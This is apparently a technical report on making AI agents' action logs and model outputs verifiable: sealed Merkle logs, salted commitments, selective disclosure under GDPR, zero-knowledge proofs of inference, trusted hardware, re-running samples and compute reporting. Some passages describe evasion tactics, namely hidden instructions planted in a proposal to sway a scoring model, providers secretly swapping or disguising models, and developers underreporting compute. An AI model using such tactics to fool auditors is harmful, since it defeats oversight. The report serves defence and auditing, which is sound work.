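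Suppose the operator restamps its March tokens in December 2026, and in 2028 someone publishes a way to forge the authority's signature. A forger can then make a token that dates the altered root, 83, to 6 March, but it lacks the second stamp from 2026 that the genuine token for root 20 has. Restamping can't rule out a forgery made before December 2026 by someone who already knew of the weakness. For that period, the best evidence is a linked stamp, an OpenTimestamps proof or a copy of the root that the customer received in March.

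Stern (2026) lists the algorithms the NSA has chosen for national security systems, including ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of ML-DSA, for general signatures and SHA-384 or SHA-512 for hashing. NIST also has a signature standard based only on hash functions, which Regenscheid (2026) describes as a conservative design with longer signatures than ML-DSA. Signature length is a minor problem for a log because the operator signs roots, not individual records. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes, so hourly signatures take up about 3.4 megabytes a month.

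CIRG encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. The operator could sign each root with both ML-DSA and the hash-based standard and tell verifiers to require both signatures, so a forger would have to break both schemes. CIRG also advises designing systems so that engineers can replace an algorithm quickly. To do this, the operator needs to know where it uses each algorithm. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA's advice includes making an inventory of these uses.

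Qualified timestamp providers that follow the European Commission's standards can adopt only algorithms on the EU's list. An operator that needs the legal presumption can keep buying qualified timestamps and add an OpenTimestamps proof to each root in case the provider's signature turns out to be weak.

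## Keeping contents hidden while opening single records

Once the operator has sealed, published and dated its log, outsiders have hashes, record counts and times, which can all reveal something about the contents. The operator also needs a way to open one disputed record without opening the rest, and to delete personal data without breaking the seal.

### Guessing a record from its hash

Guessing works against a plain hash even when the record has far more possible values than "pass" and "fail". Suppose the operator gives the customer a plain hash of the recipient's address from the email of 6 March. The customer compiles a million plausible addresses from supplier lists, competitors' websites and press directories, hashes each one and looks for a match. The whole list would take 48 seconds at the 48 microseconds per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for the Flight Recorder,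 and much less with a program that only hashes. If the address is on the list, the customer learns who received the email.

Hashing several fields together makes guessing harder, because the guesser has to get them all right at once. If two fields each have 1,000 plausible values, there are a million possible combinations. If the operator hashes the two fields separately, as in Kao's scheme, the guesser needs at most 2,000 attempts.

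*Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) describes a system, now in private pilots, that authorizes and records agents' actions. Its permanent ledger stores a plain SHA-256 hash of each action's full parameters and their size in bytes. An auditor with a candidate set of parameters can confirm an exact match, which Oswal counts as a benefit, but someone guessing the parameters can do the same. A request to open a numbered patient file can be guessed this way, though the body of an email usually contains too much unpredictable text. The stored size makes guessing easier, because if one candidate in twenty has the right length, a list of a million shrinks to 50,000.

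An inclusion proof also reveals the hash of a neighboring record. In the toy log of eight records, the proof for record 5 contains 71, the hash of record 6. A customer entitled to see only the disputed email can therefore test guesses about the next record against its hash.

The random number *r* in the commitment H(*r* ‖ *m*), called a salt, makes this guessing impractical. With a 128-bit salt, the customer has to try up to 2^128 salts for every address on its list. At a trillion attempts per second, that would take about 10^19 years per address. Each record needs its own salt, because opening a record reveals its salt. If the whole log shared one, the customer could then guess the contents of the other records. Separate salts for all 100,000 records take up only 1.6 megabytes.

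Encrypted payloads still need a salt. The Flight Recorder can encrypt its payloads, but the hash in the event record covers the unencrypted text, so someone can check guesses against the hash without decrypting anything. An operator could prevent this by adding a random number to each payload before hashing and encrypting it. Anyone who later receives the payload's key also gets the random number.

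### What a sealed log still reveals

Tool names and times are readable in the Flight Recorder's event records. Suppose they show the customer that the agent used its email tool at 10:20 on 6 March, and a newspaper published the customer's plans at noon. The customer will conclude that the agent leaked the plans, even without reading the email. The length of a record can be just as informative. Kao notes that in medical systems, a large record may correspond to a scan or to long clinical notes.

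Some fields have to stay readable because a program needs them to enforce a policy. Oswal's system discloses a field, such as the number of attachments, in full only if a policy may need it and it doesn't identify anyone. It reduces identifying fields to the part the policy needs. For example, it discloses only the domain of an email address, which is enough to tell whether the message is leaving the company. All other fields, including any that nobody has classified, stay hidden. Because the hash covers the full parameters, the operator can later hide or disclose more fields without invalidating old entries.

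Such reductions are easy to get wrong. Oswal reports that the first version of a rule for reducing a file's location to its folder kept the identifier it was supposed to remove. The project's test for leaks now searches the entire output for identifying values, not only the field where they normally appear. Even a correct reduction can identify someone, such as a lawyer who practices alone and has her own domain.

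Fixed-size records hide the length of the contents they describe. With eight hashed fields, every record in Kao's scheme takes 256 bytes plus a signature, whether it describes a one-line message or a scan. The drawback is that nobody can read or search the evidence, and the contents still have to be stored somewhere. A cloud provider that stores the encrypted payloads can see how long they are.

The operator can hide those lengths by padding the payloads with meaningless data. If the March payloads average 2 kilobytes and the largest is 10 megabytes, padding them all to the largest size turns 200 megabytes into a terabyte. Padding each one to the next power of two reveals only its rough size and at most doubles the storage.

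Batching hides the exact times as long as the operator publishes only the root of each batch. But the Flight Recorder closes a batch after every 100 events, so anyone watching the blockchain can see its anchors come faster when the agent is busy. Anchoring at fixed intervals avoids this. Longer intervals hide more, but they also give the operator more time to rewrite unanchored records.

To hide the number of records as well, the operator can add dummy records. The March agent averages 134 actions an hour. If its busiest hour has 600, filling every hour up to 600 produces 446,400 records and about 229 megabytes of log instead of 51. The extra storage is cheap, but the verifier can no longer compare the number of records with somebody else's count, so it can't tell a quiet hour from an hour with missing records.

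### Opening three records out of 100,000

When a dispute arises, the operator has to show a few records and keep the rest closed. Bindschaedler and colleagues do this by encrypting each payload with its own key and deriving all the keys from one master secret:

batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)

event key = HKDF(batch key, event ID)

HKDF is a standard function that derives one key from another and that nobody can practically run backward. With 100 events per batch, the March log has 1,000 batch keys and 100,000 event keys. Suppose an auditor is entitled to three records:

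1. The operator hands over the three event keys, the encrypted payloads, the event records and their inclusion proofs.
2. The auditor decrypts each payload, hashes the result and compares it with the payload hash in the event record.
3. The auditor follows the inclusion proof from the event record to the anchored root.

The three keys open three records and no others, even those in the same batch. But event IDs aren't secret, so anyone who obtains a batch key can derive all 100 event keys in that batch. The master secret opens the whole log. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the scheme limits disclosure when the operator cooperates with an audit, but not when a court orders the operator to surrender a batch key.

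An operator could instead give every record an independent random key, which would take 3.2 megabytes of storage for March. Nobody could then derive one key from another, but a thief who copied the whole key file could still read every record.

The operator can also disclose only part of a record. Racioppi's design stores hash commitments in place of sensitive values, so the operator can reveal a value later without keeping personal data in the log. In the email dispute, the operator could reveal the recipient and the attachment's hash while keeping the subject line hidden. With eight salted fields per record, the salts and hashes for March take up about 38 megabytes.

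The operator can't take a key back after handing it over, and an auditor can copy whatever the key opens. This kind of disclosure suits disputes about a few records. To support a claim about the whole month, the operator would have to open all 100,000 records or prove the claim without opening any, which requires zero-knowledge proofs or trusted hardware.

### Personal data in a permanent log

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to erase personal data they no longer need, and lets people request erasure. These rules conflict with a sealed log, which is meant to make removals visible. The conflict is milder while the operator has a legal duty to keep its logs, and the right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims. The operator can therefore usually keep the email of 6 March while the customer's complaint is open, but it will eventually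 have to erase most of the other records.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, finalized its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) in July. The guidelines only partly cover a chain that a single organization runs for itself, but they recommend the same protective measures for it. Under the guidelines, technical impossibility doesn't excuse a failure to comply, and an organization may not assume that it can keep data for as long as the blockchain exists. If nobody planned for deletion, complying may mean deleting the whole chain.

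The guidelines discuss several ways to avoid storing readable data. What matters for erasure is how somebody could still connect the leftover to a person:

| What stays in the log | What the operator destroys | How somebody could still make the link |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | The record | By guessing the contents |
| Salted hash | The record and the salt | With a leaked or badly chosen salt, or by breaking the hash function |
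| Perfectly hiding commitment | The record and the random number | With a leaked copy of the random number |
| Encrypted record | The key | With a leaked key, or by breaking the cipher |

A commitment is perfectly hiding if it fits every possible value equally well, so that even unlimited computing power can't recover the original. Suppose that in the toy hash 1 stands for "approved", 2 stands for "refused", and the salt goes on the left. With salt 58, "approved" gives 3 × 58 + 7 × 1 = 181, which becomes 81. With salt 89, "refused" gives 3 × 89 + 7 × 2 = 281, which also becomes 81. Somebody who sees only the 81 can't tell which decision was recorded, but the operator can open it as either one.

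Real schemes prevent this by making the second salt impractically hard to find. The best-known, the Pedersen commitment, often relies on elliptic curves. If somebody broke that mathematics, the contents would stay hidden, but an operator could open its old commitments to new values, and a timestamp would not expose the switch. For an audit log, a salted hash is safer, even though it doesn't hide the contents perfectly.

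### Whether the leftover hash is personal data

The EDPB considers the hash personal data as long as the operator still has the record and the salt. Once the operator deletes the salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original, provided the salt never leaked. Selective disclosure complicates this because an auditor who opened a record also received its salt. The operator has to track who holds which salts and keys and have those copies deleted too.

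The guidelines are somewhat inconsistent about hashes. One passage accepts keyed hashes and commitments on a blockchain when storing personal data there is necessary, but a later one advises against recording hashed personal data at all. In its report on the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) declined requests to recognize particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. An operator can reduce its legal risk by keeping the record hashes in its own storage and publishing only the root of each batch.

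Whether data counts as personal may also depend on who holds it. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) follow a ruling by the EU's highest court that the same data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. The test is whether the holder could identify someone by "means reasonably likely to be used". The consultation on the draft ends on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the details may still change.

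Under the draft, a salted hash would be personal data for the operator that holds the salt but probably anonymous for a customer with no way to get it. It would probably not be anonymous for a regulator that can legally demand the salt, because the draft treats legal access as a means reasonably likely to be used. For an auditor working on the operator's behalf, the hash would be assessed from the operator's position. If the hash has no salt and trying the possible inputs takes 48 seconds, it is hard to argue that the hash is anonymous for anyone. A contract that forbids guessing would not be enough by itself, because the draft accepts contractual terms only as a complement to technical measures.

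### Checking the log after an erasure

The log stays checkable if the operator deletes a record's contents and salt but leaves its hash in the Merkle tree. Suppose the operator does this to record 5 in the toy log. To prove record 6, whose hash is 71, it supplies record 5's hash, 29, along with 14 and 90. The verifier computes 84, then 50, then the root, 20, as before. If the operator had also deleted the 29, it could no longer prove record 6.

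*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses this approach in a gateway that authorizes agents' actions. Erasing a record clears its encrypted payload but keeps the row, so the hash chain remains unbroken. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026) also deletes the content and keeps the hash, and describes the solution as independent of any particular legal framework. That is true of the log's integrity, but whether the erasure is legally sufficient depends on what someone can still do with the remaining hash. The paper leaves GDPR compliance to separate analysis.

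Destroying a key erases a record only if the operator cannot compute the key again. In the Flight Recorder, deleting an event key does not erase the record while the batch key exists, so Bindschaedler and colleagues require the operator to destroy or replace the batch key. Under their formula, the master secret can regenerate the batch key, so the operator must destroy that secret too. To erase one March record, the operator would first save the other 99 event keys in that batch and the other 999 batch keys, about 35 kilobytes in total, then destroy the batch key and the master secret. If each event had an independent random key, the operator would need to delete only that record's key.

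An outsider can't easily confirm that a record has been deleted. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) finds that in databases AI systems use to search text by meaning, entries marked as deleted can remain recoverable from storage after searches stop returning them. The paper proposes destroying the encryption key and issuing a signed proof of its destruction. The signed proof lets an auditor hold the operator to its claim, but a copy of the key could still exist in a forgotten backup.

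An operator could also use privacy as a pretext for erasing an embarrassing record. It should therefore add a new entry for every erasure, giving the erased record's position, the date and the legal ground, but not the person's name. A verifier can then count the erasures and ask why the operator erased the email of 6 March after the customer complained. If each field has its own salt, the operator can erase the recipient's name and keep the time, the tool and the grant number. Before erasing the name, it can also have an auditor compare the recipient with the authorization server's log and seal the verdict. The verdict will still be available after the erasure.

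## Proving facts about hidden records

A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator support a claim about every external email in March without showing the verifier any record. The operator runs an agreed computation on the hidden records and produces a file, called the proof. The verifier can use this file to check that the computation gave the stated result, but learns nothing else about the records. Cryptographers call the operator the prover.

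### How a proof is built

The prover first writes the computation as equations, called constraints. Suppose *e* is 1 if a record describes an external email and 0 if it doesn't, and *a* is 1 if the record shows an approval and 0 if it doesn't. The rule that every external email needs an approval becomes

e × (1 − a) = 0.

The left side is 1 only for an external email without an approval. Two more constraints, e × (1 − e) = 0 and a × (1 − a) = 0, ensure that e and a are each either 0 or 1. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, usually the whole numbers below some prime, which wrap around like the hours on a clock. If the prime is 97, then 60 + 50 = 13. Real systems use much larger primes.

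The hidden records and all the intermediate results form the witness. The prover commits to the witness before it knows what the verifier will check. Later, it can reveal a single value computed from the witness and prove that the value fits the commitment.

Checking the constraints one by one would take the verifier as long as the original computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey with new measurements, explains how the sumcheck protocol avoids this. The protocol suits language models because they spend most of their time multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and each entry in the result is a long sum of products.

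Suppose one entry comes from the hidden lists 2, 3, 1, 4 and 5, 1, 2, 3. The sum is 2 × 5 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 27. The prover labels the four positions with the values of *x* and *y*: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). It then turns each list into a formula that gives the right number at each position:

A(x, y) = 2 − x + y + 2xy

B(x, y) = 5 − 3x − 4y + 5xy

After the prover has committed to both lists, the check runs as follows:

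1. The prover claims that the sum is 27. It adds up A × B for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving *x* open, and sends the result, 13 − 4x + 5x². The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 13 and 14, and confirms that they add up to 27.
2. The verifier picks a random value for *x*, say 2. The formula gives 25, so the prover now has to show that the sum for x = 2 is 25.
3. The prover sends −5y + 30y². The verifier tries y = 0 and y = 1, gets 0 and 25, and confirms the total.
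4. The verifier picks a random value for *y*, say 3, and the formula gives 255.
5. The prover reveals A(2, 3) = 15 and B(2, 3) = 17, and proves that both fit the commitments. Their product is 255, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 28. It has to send a false formula in step 1, such as 13 − 2x + 4x², which gives 13 at x = 0 and 15 at x = 1, for a total of 28. This formula matches the true one only at x = 0 and x = 2. The lie would have succeeded here because the verifier happened to pick 2, but the chance of picking a matching value is negligible in a field with 2^256 numbers. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds.

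The numbers 15 and 17 still reveal a little about the lists, so a zero-knowledge system hides such values behind random ones. Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that a tool called VEIL adds this protection to one family of proof systems with only about 3% more work.

Some functions in a language model, such as exponentials, are awkward to express with additions and multiplications. For these, the prover and verifier agree on a table that lists every valid input with its output. An 8-bit input needs 256 rows. The prover commits to how often it used each row, and a random check confirms that the pairs it used match those counts. An invented pair has no row in the table, so the check fails. Benno, Centelles and colleagues (2026) built Jolt Atlas, which applies such lookups directly to the operations in ONNX, a common file format for models.

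With the Fiat–Shamir method, the verifier doesn't have to be online to pick the random numbers. The prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the hash as the next random number. The prover can't predict the hash, so it can't tailor its messages to fit. The proof then becomes a file that anyone can check later.

### Every external email has an approval

For the March log, the two sides first agree on the public inputs, which are the root, the record count of 100,000 and the list of the company's own email domains. The records and their salts stay hidden. For each record, the constraints do the following:

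1. Hash the salt and the record.
2. Combine the hash with its neighbors up the Merkle tree and confirm that the result is the published root.
3. Read the tool and the recipient, and set *e* to 1 if the agent sent an email outside the company's domains.
4. Read the approval field and set *a*.
5. Check that e × (1 − a) = 0.

The published record count prevents the operator from skipping a record. The verifier learns that every external email in the log has an approval, but not how many external emails there are or who received them.

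Most of the work is hashing. SHA-256 operates on individual bits, and each 64-byte block takes roughly 25,000 constraints. If a record with its salt fills five blocks and each step up the tree takes two, checking every record's path separately requires 3.9 million blocks. Building the whole tree once inside the proof requires about 700,000 blocks, or some 17 billion constraints. Hash functions designed for proofs, such as Poseidon2, need far fewer constraints. But the operator has to use such a function when it seals the log, and cryptographers have studied these functions for less time than SHA-256.

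An operator that has correctly flagged external emails in the tree, as Crosby and Wallach propose, can limit the proof to those records. If March had 2,000 external emails, the operator would hash only those emails and the parts of the tree around them.

The choice of field matters even more. Somebody confirmed the 6 March email in the chat window, so the agent's log may well show an approval and the email would pass the test, but Policy P-7 requires a grant from the authorization server. To test for a grant, the operator also has to commit to the server's log and prove that each external email matches a grant with the same recipient, the same attachment hash and an earlier approval time. A lookup can prove this, using the grants as the table.

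The email of 6 March has no matching grant, so the operator can't produce a valid proof that every email complied. It could prove that exactly one email lacks a grant, by showing that e × (1 − a) adds up to 1 over the whole log. It could also say that its software failed, so the contract should state that a missing proof counts as a failed check. Even a valid proof covers only the contents of the records, so a false record can pass.

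Software for such questions is already on sale. *Space and Time Launches AI Data Verification Platform* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes a product that lets AI agents verify calculations on private business data without seeing the records. The product builds on Proof of SQL, a system for proving the results of database queries. The March question could be written as a query that counts external emails without a grant.

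### Proving which model produced an output

An inference log shows what a model supposedly answered, but not which model produced the answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. To rule this out, the provider commits to a model's weights once and then proves that each answer came from those weights.

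Scaramuzza and colleagues describe how a bank could show an auditor that its credit scores come from the approved model. The bank hashes a bundle containing the compiled model, its weights and its lookup tables, and uses a Merkle root to commit to the inputs that the regulator approved. The proof shows that the committed model, run on one of those inputs, produced the stated result. The auditor receives the proof, a key for checking it, the bundle's hash and the Merkle root, but neither the model nor the applicants' data. If the bank changes anything in the bundle, the hash changes and the old proofs no longer apply to the new model.

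Proving what a language model computed takes far longer than running the model. Developers usually report speed in tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes (unrelated to timestamp tokens). Most of the figures below come from the survey by Xia and colleagues.

| System | Model | Reported speed | Seconds per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds per run | 0.68 | Server without a graphics chip |
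| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | 0.39 | One A100 chip |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | about 3.3 tokens a second | 0.30 | Server without a graphics chip |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 174 tokens a minute | 0.34 | Server without a graphics chip |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 86 tokens a minute | 0.70 | Server without a graphics chip |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second | 0.019 | One H100 chip |
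| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens a second | 0.009 | One H100 chip |

Xia and colleagues warn against ranking the systems by such figures, because the hardware, security levels and rounding differ. In their own runs, DeepProve processed 57 tokens a minute, fairly close to the 64 its developers had reported. A revised version of zkLLM's public code fell further short of its reported speed. At the speed they measured for one layer, a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 25 minutes, nearly twice the time reported for a 13-billion-parameter model.

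*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) gains part of its speed by proving the finished answer all at once, which avoids encoding the computationally heavier process of generating it. Spreading the proving over several machines raises the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

Attestable, a startup, announced much faster proofs in August 2026. Its proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 mebibytes long and take less than a second to check, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The system handled up to 16,000 tokens of text at a time, a sixteenth of what the model can handle. As of 12 August, Attestable had not named its proof system or published a security analysis, so a verifier could not judge how hard a proof would be to forge.

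FlashProve, which Anthropic and outside collaborators released in November, is easier to examine because its code is public. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the main figures. The system takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Proving uses about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

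Suppose the agent in the running example used this model, with 1,024 tokens for each of its 100,000 actions. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 would need about 11 days to prove the whole month's actions. The proofs would fill 1.9 terabytes, and a verifier with 24 threads would need nearly 20 days to check them all. For just the email of 6 March, the operator would make one proof and the customer would check it.

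### Why proving is slow

AI chips are built for arithmetic with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The witness is also much larger than the model because it contains every intermediate result, and the prover must commit to all of it. Xia and colleagues found that DeepProve needed 260 gigabytes of main memory to prove a 1,024-token run of a model with only 270 million parameters.

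No single step accounts for most of the time in every system, which makes proving hard to speed up. When Xia and colleagues tested zkLLM on 1,024 tokens, opening commitments took the most time, 36% of the total. On 2,048 tokens, computing the witness took 44%. They then made four changes to the software, some of which helped and some of which hurt, and together these cut the total from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Special chips may do better, but only three of the twenty hardware designs they reviewed had been tested on neural networks, all of them for images.

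Still, the computation needed for these proofs has fallen quickly. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) described proofs as thousands of times slower than running a model and infeasible for large ones. Nine months later, FlashProve handled a 400-billion-parameter model, although the model uses only about 17 billion of those parameters for each token.

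### When a full proof is worth its cost

Scaramuzza and colleagues built ZKMLOps, software that manages audits with different proof systems, and used it to compare full proofs with methods that need less computation. They conclude that a full proof is the right choice when an auditor asks about one output, is not online while the operator makes the proof, and may need to check it again months later. The case of the disputed email meets these conditions.

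The tests mainly used small models. One model with 110 parameters predicts whether a person has a high income. Running it takes 4.7 millionths of a second, and proving that run takes about 0.6 seconds, a wait few auditors would mind. For image models with 400,000 to 3.5 million parameters, proving a run always took nearly 8 seconds, because the proof system padded the models to the same size.

For a continuous stream of outputs, Scaramuzza and colleagues prefer to prove a random sample and put the rest in a hash chain. If the operator proves one output in a thousand, the average time per output for the income model should fall to about 0.6 milliseconds. Their measurement at that rate is unreliable because the stream had only 300 inputs. Another small model's measured time was shorter than its time without proofs, presumably because the program never picked an input to prove.

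A sample also gives a weaker guarantee. If the operator proves 100 of the 100,000 outputs in March, the sample has a 0.1% chance of including a particular forged one. To check a disputed output, the customer would have to ask for a proof of that output.

### How a valid proof can mislead

A proof system is sound if nobody can feasibly produce a valid proof of a false statement. Software that implements a mathematically sound system may still be unsound, most simply because a programmer forgot a constraint. If nothing in the March proof connects *e* to the recipient's address, the operator can set *e* to 0 in every record, and the proof will pass with no email counted as external.

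Tests with honest data don't reveal a missing constraint, because a correct statement passes with or without it. Xia and colleagues also tested their zkLLM code with damaged data. It rejected corrupted intermediate results and shortened inputs and weight files. But when they changed the values of the weights, the proof still passed, because nothing tied those values to the claim. An operator using that code could have substituted a different model of the same size.

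Mistakes in the Fiat–Shamir step can be just as serious. The hash has to cover the claim and every message the prover has sent. If a programmer leaves out the claimed sum and the first formula, the prover can work out the random number before choosing them. In the sumcheck example, a prover that knows the number will be 2 can claim a sum of 28 and send the false formula 13 − 2x + 4x², and the rest of the check will pass.

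Even correct software may prove less than the customer assumes. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps a large model's structure and parameter count but chooses weights that make it behave like a much smaller model. The proof is valid, because the provider did run the model it had committed to. To guard against this, the customer should require that the proof of an output use the same commitment as the test results it relied on when buying the model.

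Rounding causes a subtler problem, because most proof systems work with a copy of the model whose numbers have been rounded to fit the field. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the resulting error at up to one part in a thousand. If a bank rejects applicants who score below 600, an error of that size could move a score by 0.6 points and turn a 600.3 into a 599.7. The proof would then confirm a rejection that the original model didn't make. In a language model, a small error can change one word, which can change the rest of the answer. If the rounded model performs well enough, the provider can avoid the mismatch by giving customers that model.

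Computer-checked mathematics can rule out some of these errors. Dalal used Anthropic's model Claude to write the main theorems about VEIL in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove that their protocol is sound and to write one of its two verifiers. Pogorelec notes that someone still has to confirm by hand that the Lean statements, the paper and the running code describe the same system.

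### Running the check on trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can do the same job much faster. The chip runs a program in isolation, encrypts the program's memory, and signs a report, called an attestation, that contains a hash of the loaded software. The verifier accepts the result because it trusts the chip.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designed such a system for public agencies that use a language model to help score research proposals. If the agency published its scoring rules, applicants could write for the model. If it keeps them secret, a rejected applicant can't tell whether the agency followed them. The design works as follows:

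1. The agency hashes the approved model, scoring rules, prompt and software, and publishes the hashes in a public log.
2. The chip hashes what it has loaded and signs the result, along with a random number from the verifier that prevents the agency from reusing an old report.
3. An independent verifier compares the report with the published hashes.
4. The program in the chip hashes the proposal, runs the model and hashes the output. It signs these hashes, the output and a trusted timestamp with a key that exists only inside the chip.
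5. The agency stores the signed bundle in an append-only log.

An auditor can later confirm that the approved model and rules were in use, that the file in the bundle is the one the applicant submitted, and that nobody changed the score afterward. These checks don't show that the score was fair. An applicant could hide instructions to the model in a proposal's hidden text, so Bicakci also has a program remove that text before the proposal enters the chip. Because that program runs outside the chip, the auditor has to check separately that it didn't remove anything else.

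The operator in the running example could load the March log, the authorization server's log and the checking program into such a chip. The program would recompute the roots, match each email with a grant and sign the answer. The customer or its expert would have to read the program, because the attestation shows which code ran but not whether it was correct. The whole check might take seconds with ordinary hashing.

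Scaramuzza and colleagues cite tests on older chips and image models in which trusted hardware slowed computation by a factor of 1.05 to 2.13. Bicakci doesn't measure the slowdown for language models and advises agencies to do so. The design dates from April 2026, when Bicakci considered zero-knowledge proofs too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters. FlashProve has weakened that argument, but a 72-fold overhead is still a good reason for an agency with thousands of proposals to prefer trusted hardware.

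The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the software built into the chip, the service that checks the reports and whoever approves the published hashes. Bicakci recommends that an independent body approve the hashes, because an agency that approves its own software has a conflict of interest.

The operator's physical control of the machine is a greater concern in an audit. According to noze, NVIDIA says the protection on its H100 chip does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. A customer that suspects the operator should ask for the check to run in someone else's data center. Rival governments may not accept trusted hardware at all if one of them could pressure the manufacturer.

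Good isolation doesn't make a provider trustworthy in other respects. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a test in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala, which runs models only on trusted hardware. The incident alone doesn't show that the chips failed, since a leak could have happened elsewhere. Miller advises auditors to compare the attestations with the published source code, and describes public logs that preserve both so that auditors can later check what ran on a given day.

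### Re-running a sample

An auditor who is allowed to see the model and some of its inputs can run it again. The results rarely match exactly, because graphics chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. A hash of the model's internal numbers would therefore change even if the operator had been honest, so the auditor has to compare the two runs by measuring how much their numbers differ.

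Pal and colleagues compared honest re-runs of a model with runs of altered versions, using the scores that a model assigns to every possible next token. They ran several small Llama and Qwen models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on three-token sequences and added up the differences in the scores. Honest re-runs differed by at most 10.9. The smallest difference from an altered model was 471, after a single step of further training on one example. Rounding the weights to 8 bits produced a difference of at least 3,499. They recommend treating a total above 15 to 20 as a sign of a different model.

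The wide gap makes this a promising test, although short sequences are easier to reproduce than a long agent run. The operator also has to save the scores, since most logs keep only the chosen words. The words alone are weaker evidence because, if the model picks them at random, a dishonest operator can claim that an unlikely word was chance, unless the operator committed to the random seed beforehand.

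The auditor should choose the sample at random after the operator has sealed the log. If the operator used a cheaper model for 1% of the March actions, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). The sample adds 0.3% to the month's computing, but the auditor needs hardware that can run the model. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes this need for a powerful graphics chip as the main drawback of non-cryptographic checks.

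### Choosing a method

| Method | Extra computing | Whom or what the verifier must trust | Who sees the contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 72 to 94 times normal use with FlashProve | The proof system and its software | Only the operator |
| Trusted hardware | Up to about twice normal use in older tests | The chip's maker, its software and whoever approves the program | Only the operator, if the isolation holds |
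| Re-running a sample | Only the sampled runs | The auditor, and luck for rare violations | The auditor sees the model and the sampled inputs |

Trusted hardware is probably the best choice for the customer's question about March, since the check is a short program and the customer can insist on a neutral data center. A zero-knowledge proof is better if the two sides can't agree on a chip or a location, or if many customers want to check the same result for years. Re-running suits an auditor who already works inside the company.

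An operator doesn't have to choose in advance. Xia and colleagues suggest committing to the computation as it happens and making proofs later, on demand or for random samples. To allow this for the email of 6 March, the operator should have committed to the model's weights before that day and sealed the input, output, settings and random seed in the log. It also has to keep the weights themselves, because if it deletes an old model after an upgrade, nobody can prove or re-run anything that model did.

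## Checking the record of a training run

A proof that a particular model produced an answer doesn't show how the developer trained that model. The developer is the operator here, and regulators, publishers and rival states now have to trust its account of the training.

### What outsiders want to confirm

Training repeats one step many times, perhaps 100,000 for a large model. In the forward pass, the model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token. The software then computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass, or backpropagation, it calculates how much each weight contributed to the loss. It then adjusts every weight slightly.

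Regulators mostly ask about computing power. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for every token of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and read about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will pass that threshold by the end of 2028.

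*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds only as a first filter. Crossing one leads to a notice to the regulator and then to closer scrutiny, such as tests and risk assessments. A developer that wants to avoid this scrutiny therefore has a reason to underreport its compute. According to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, the EU relies on developers to report their own compute, as the US did under a threshold of 10^26 operations that was revoked in 2025.

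Outside estimates are a poor check on developers' reports of their training compute. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, though that figure also rests on the company's word.

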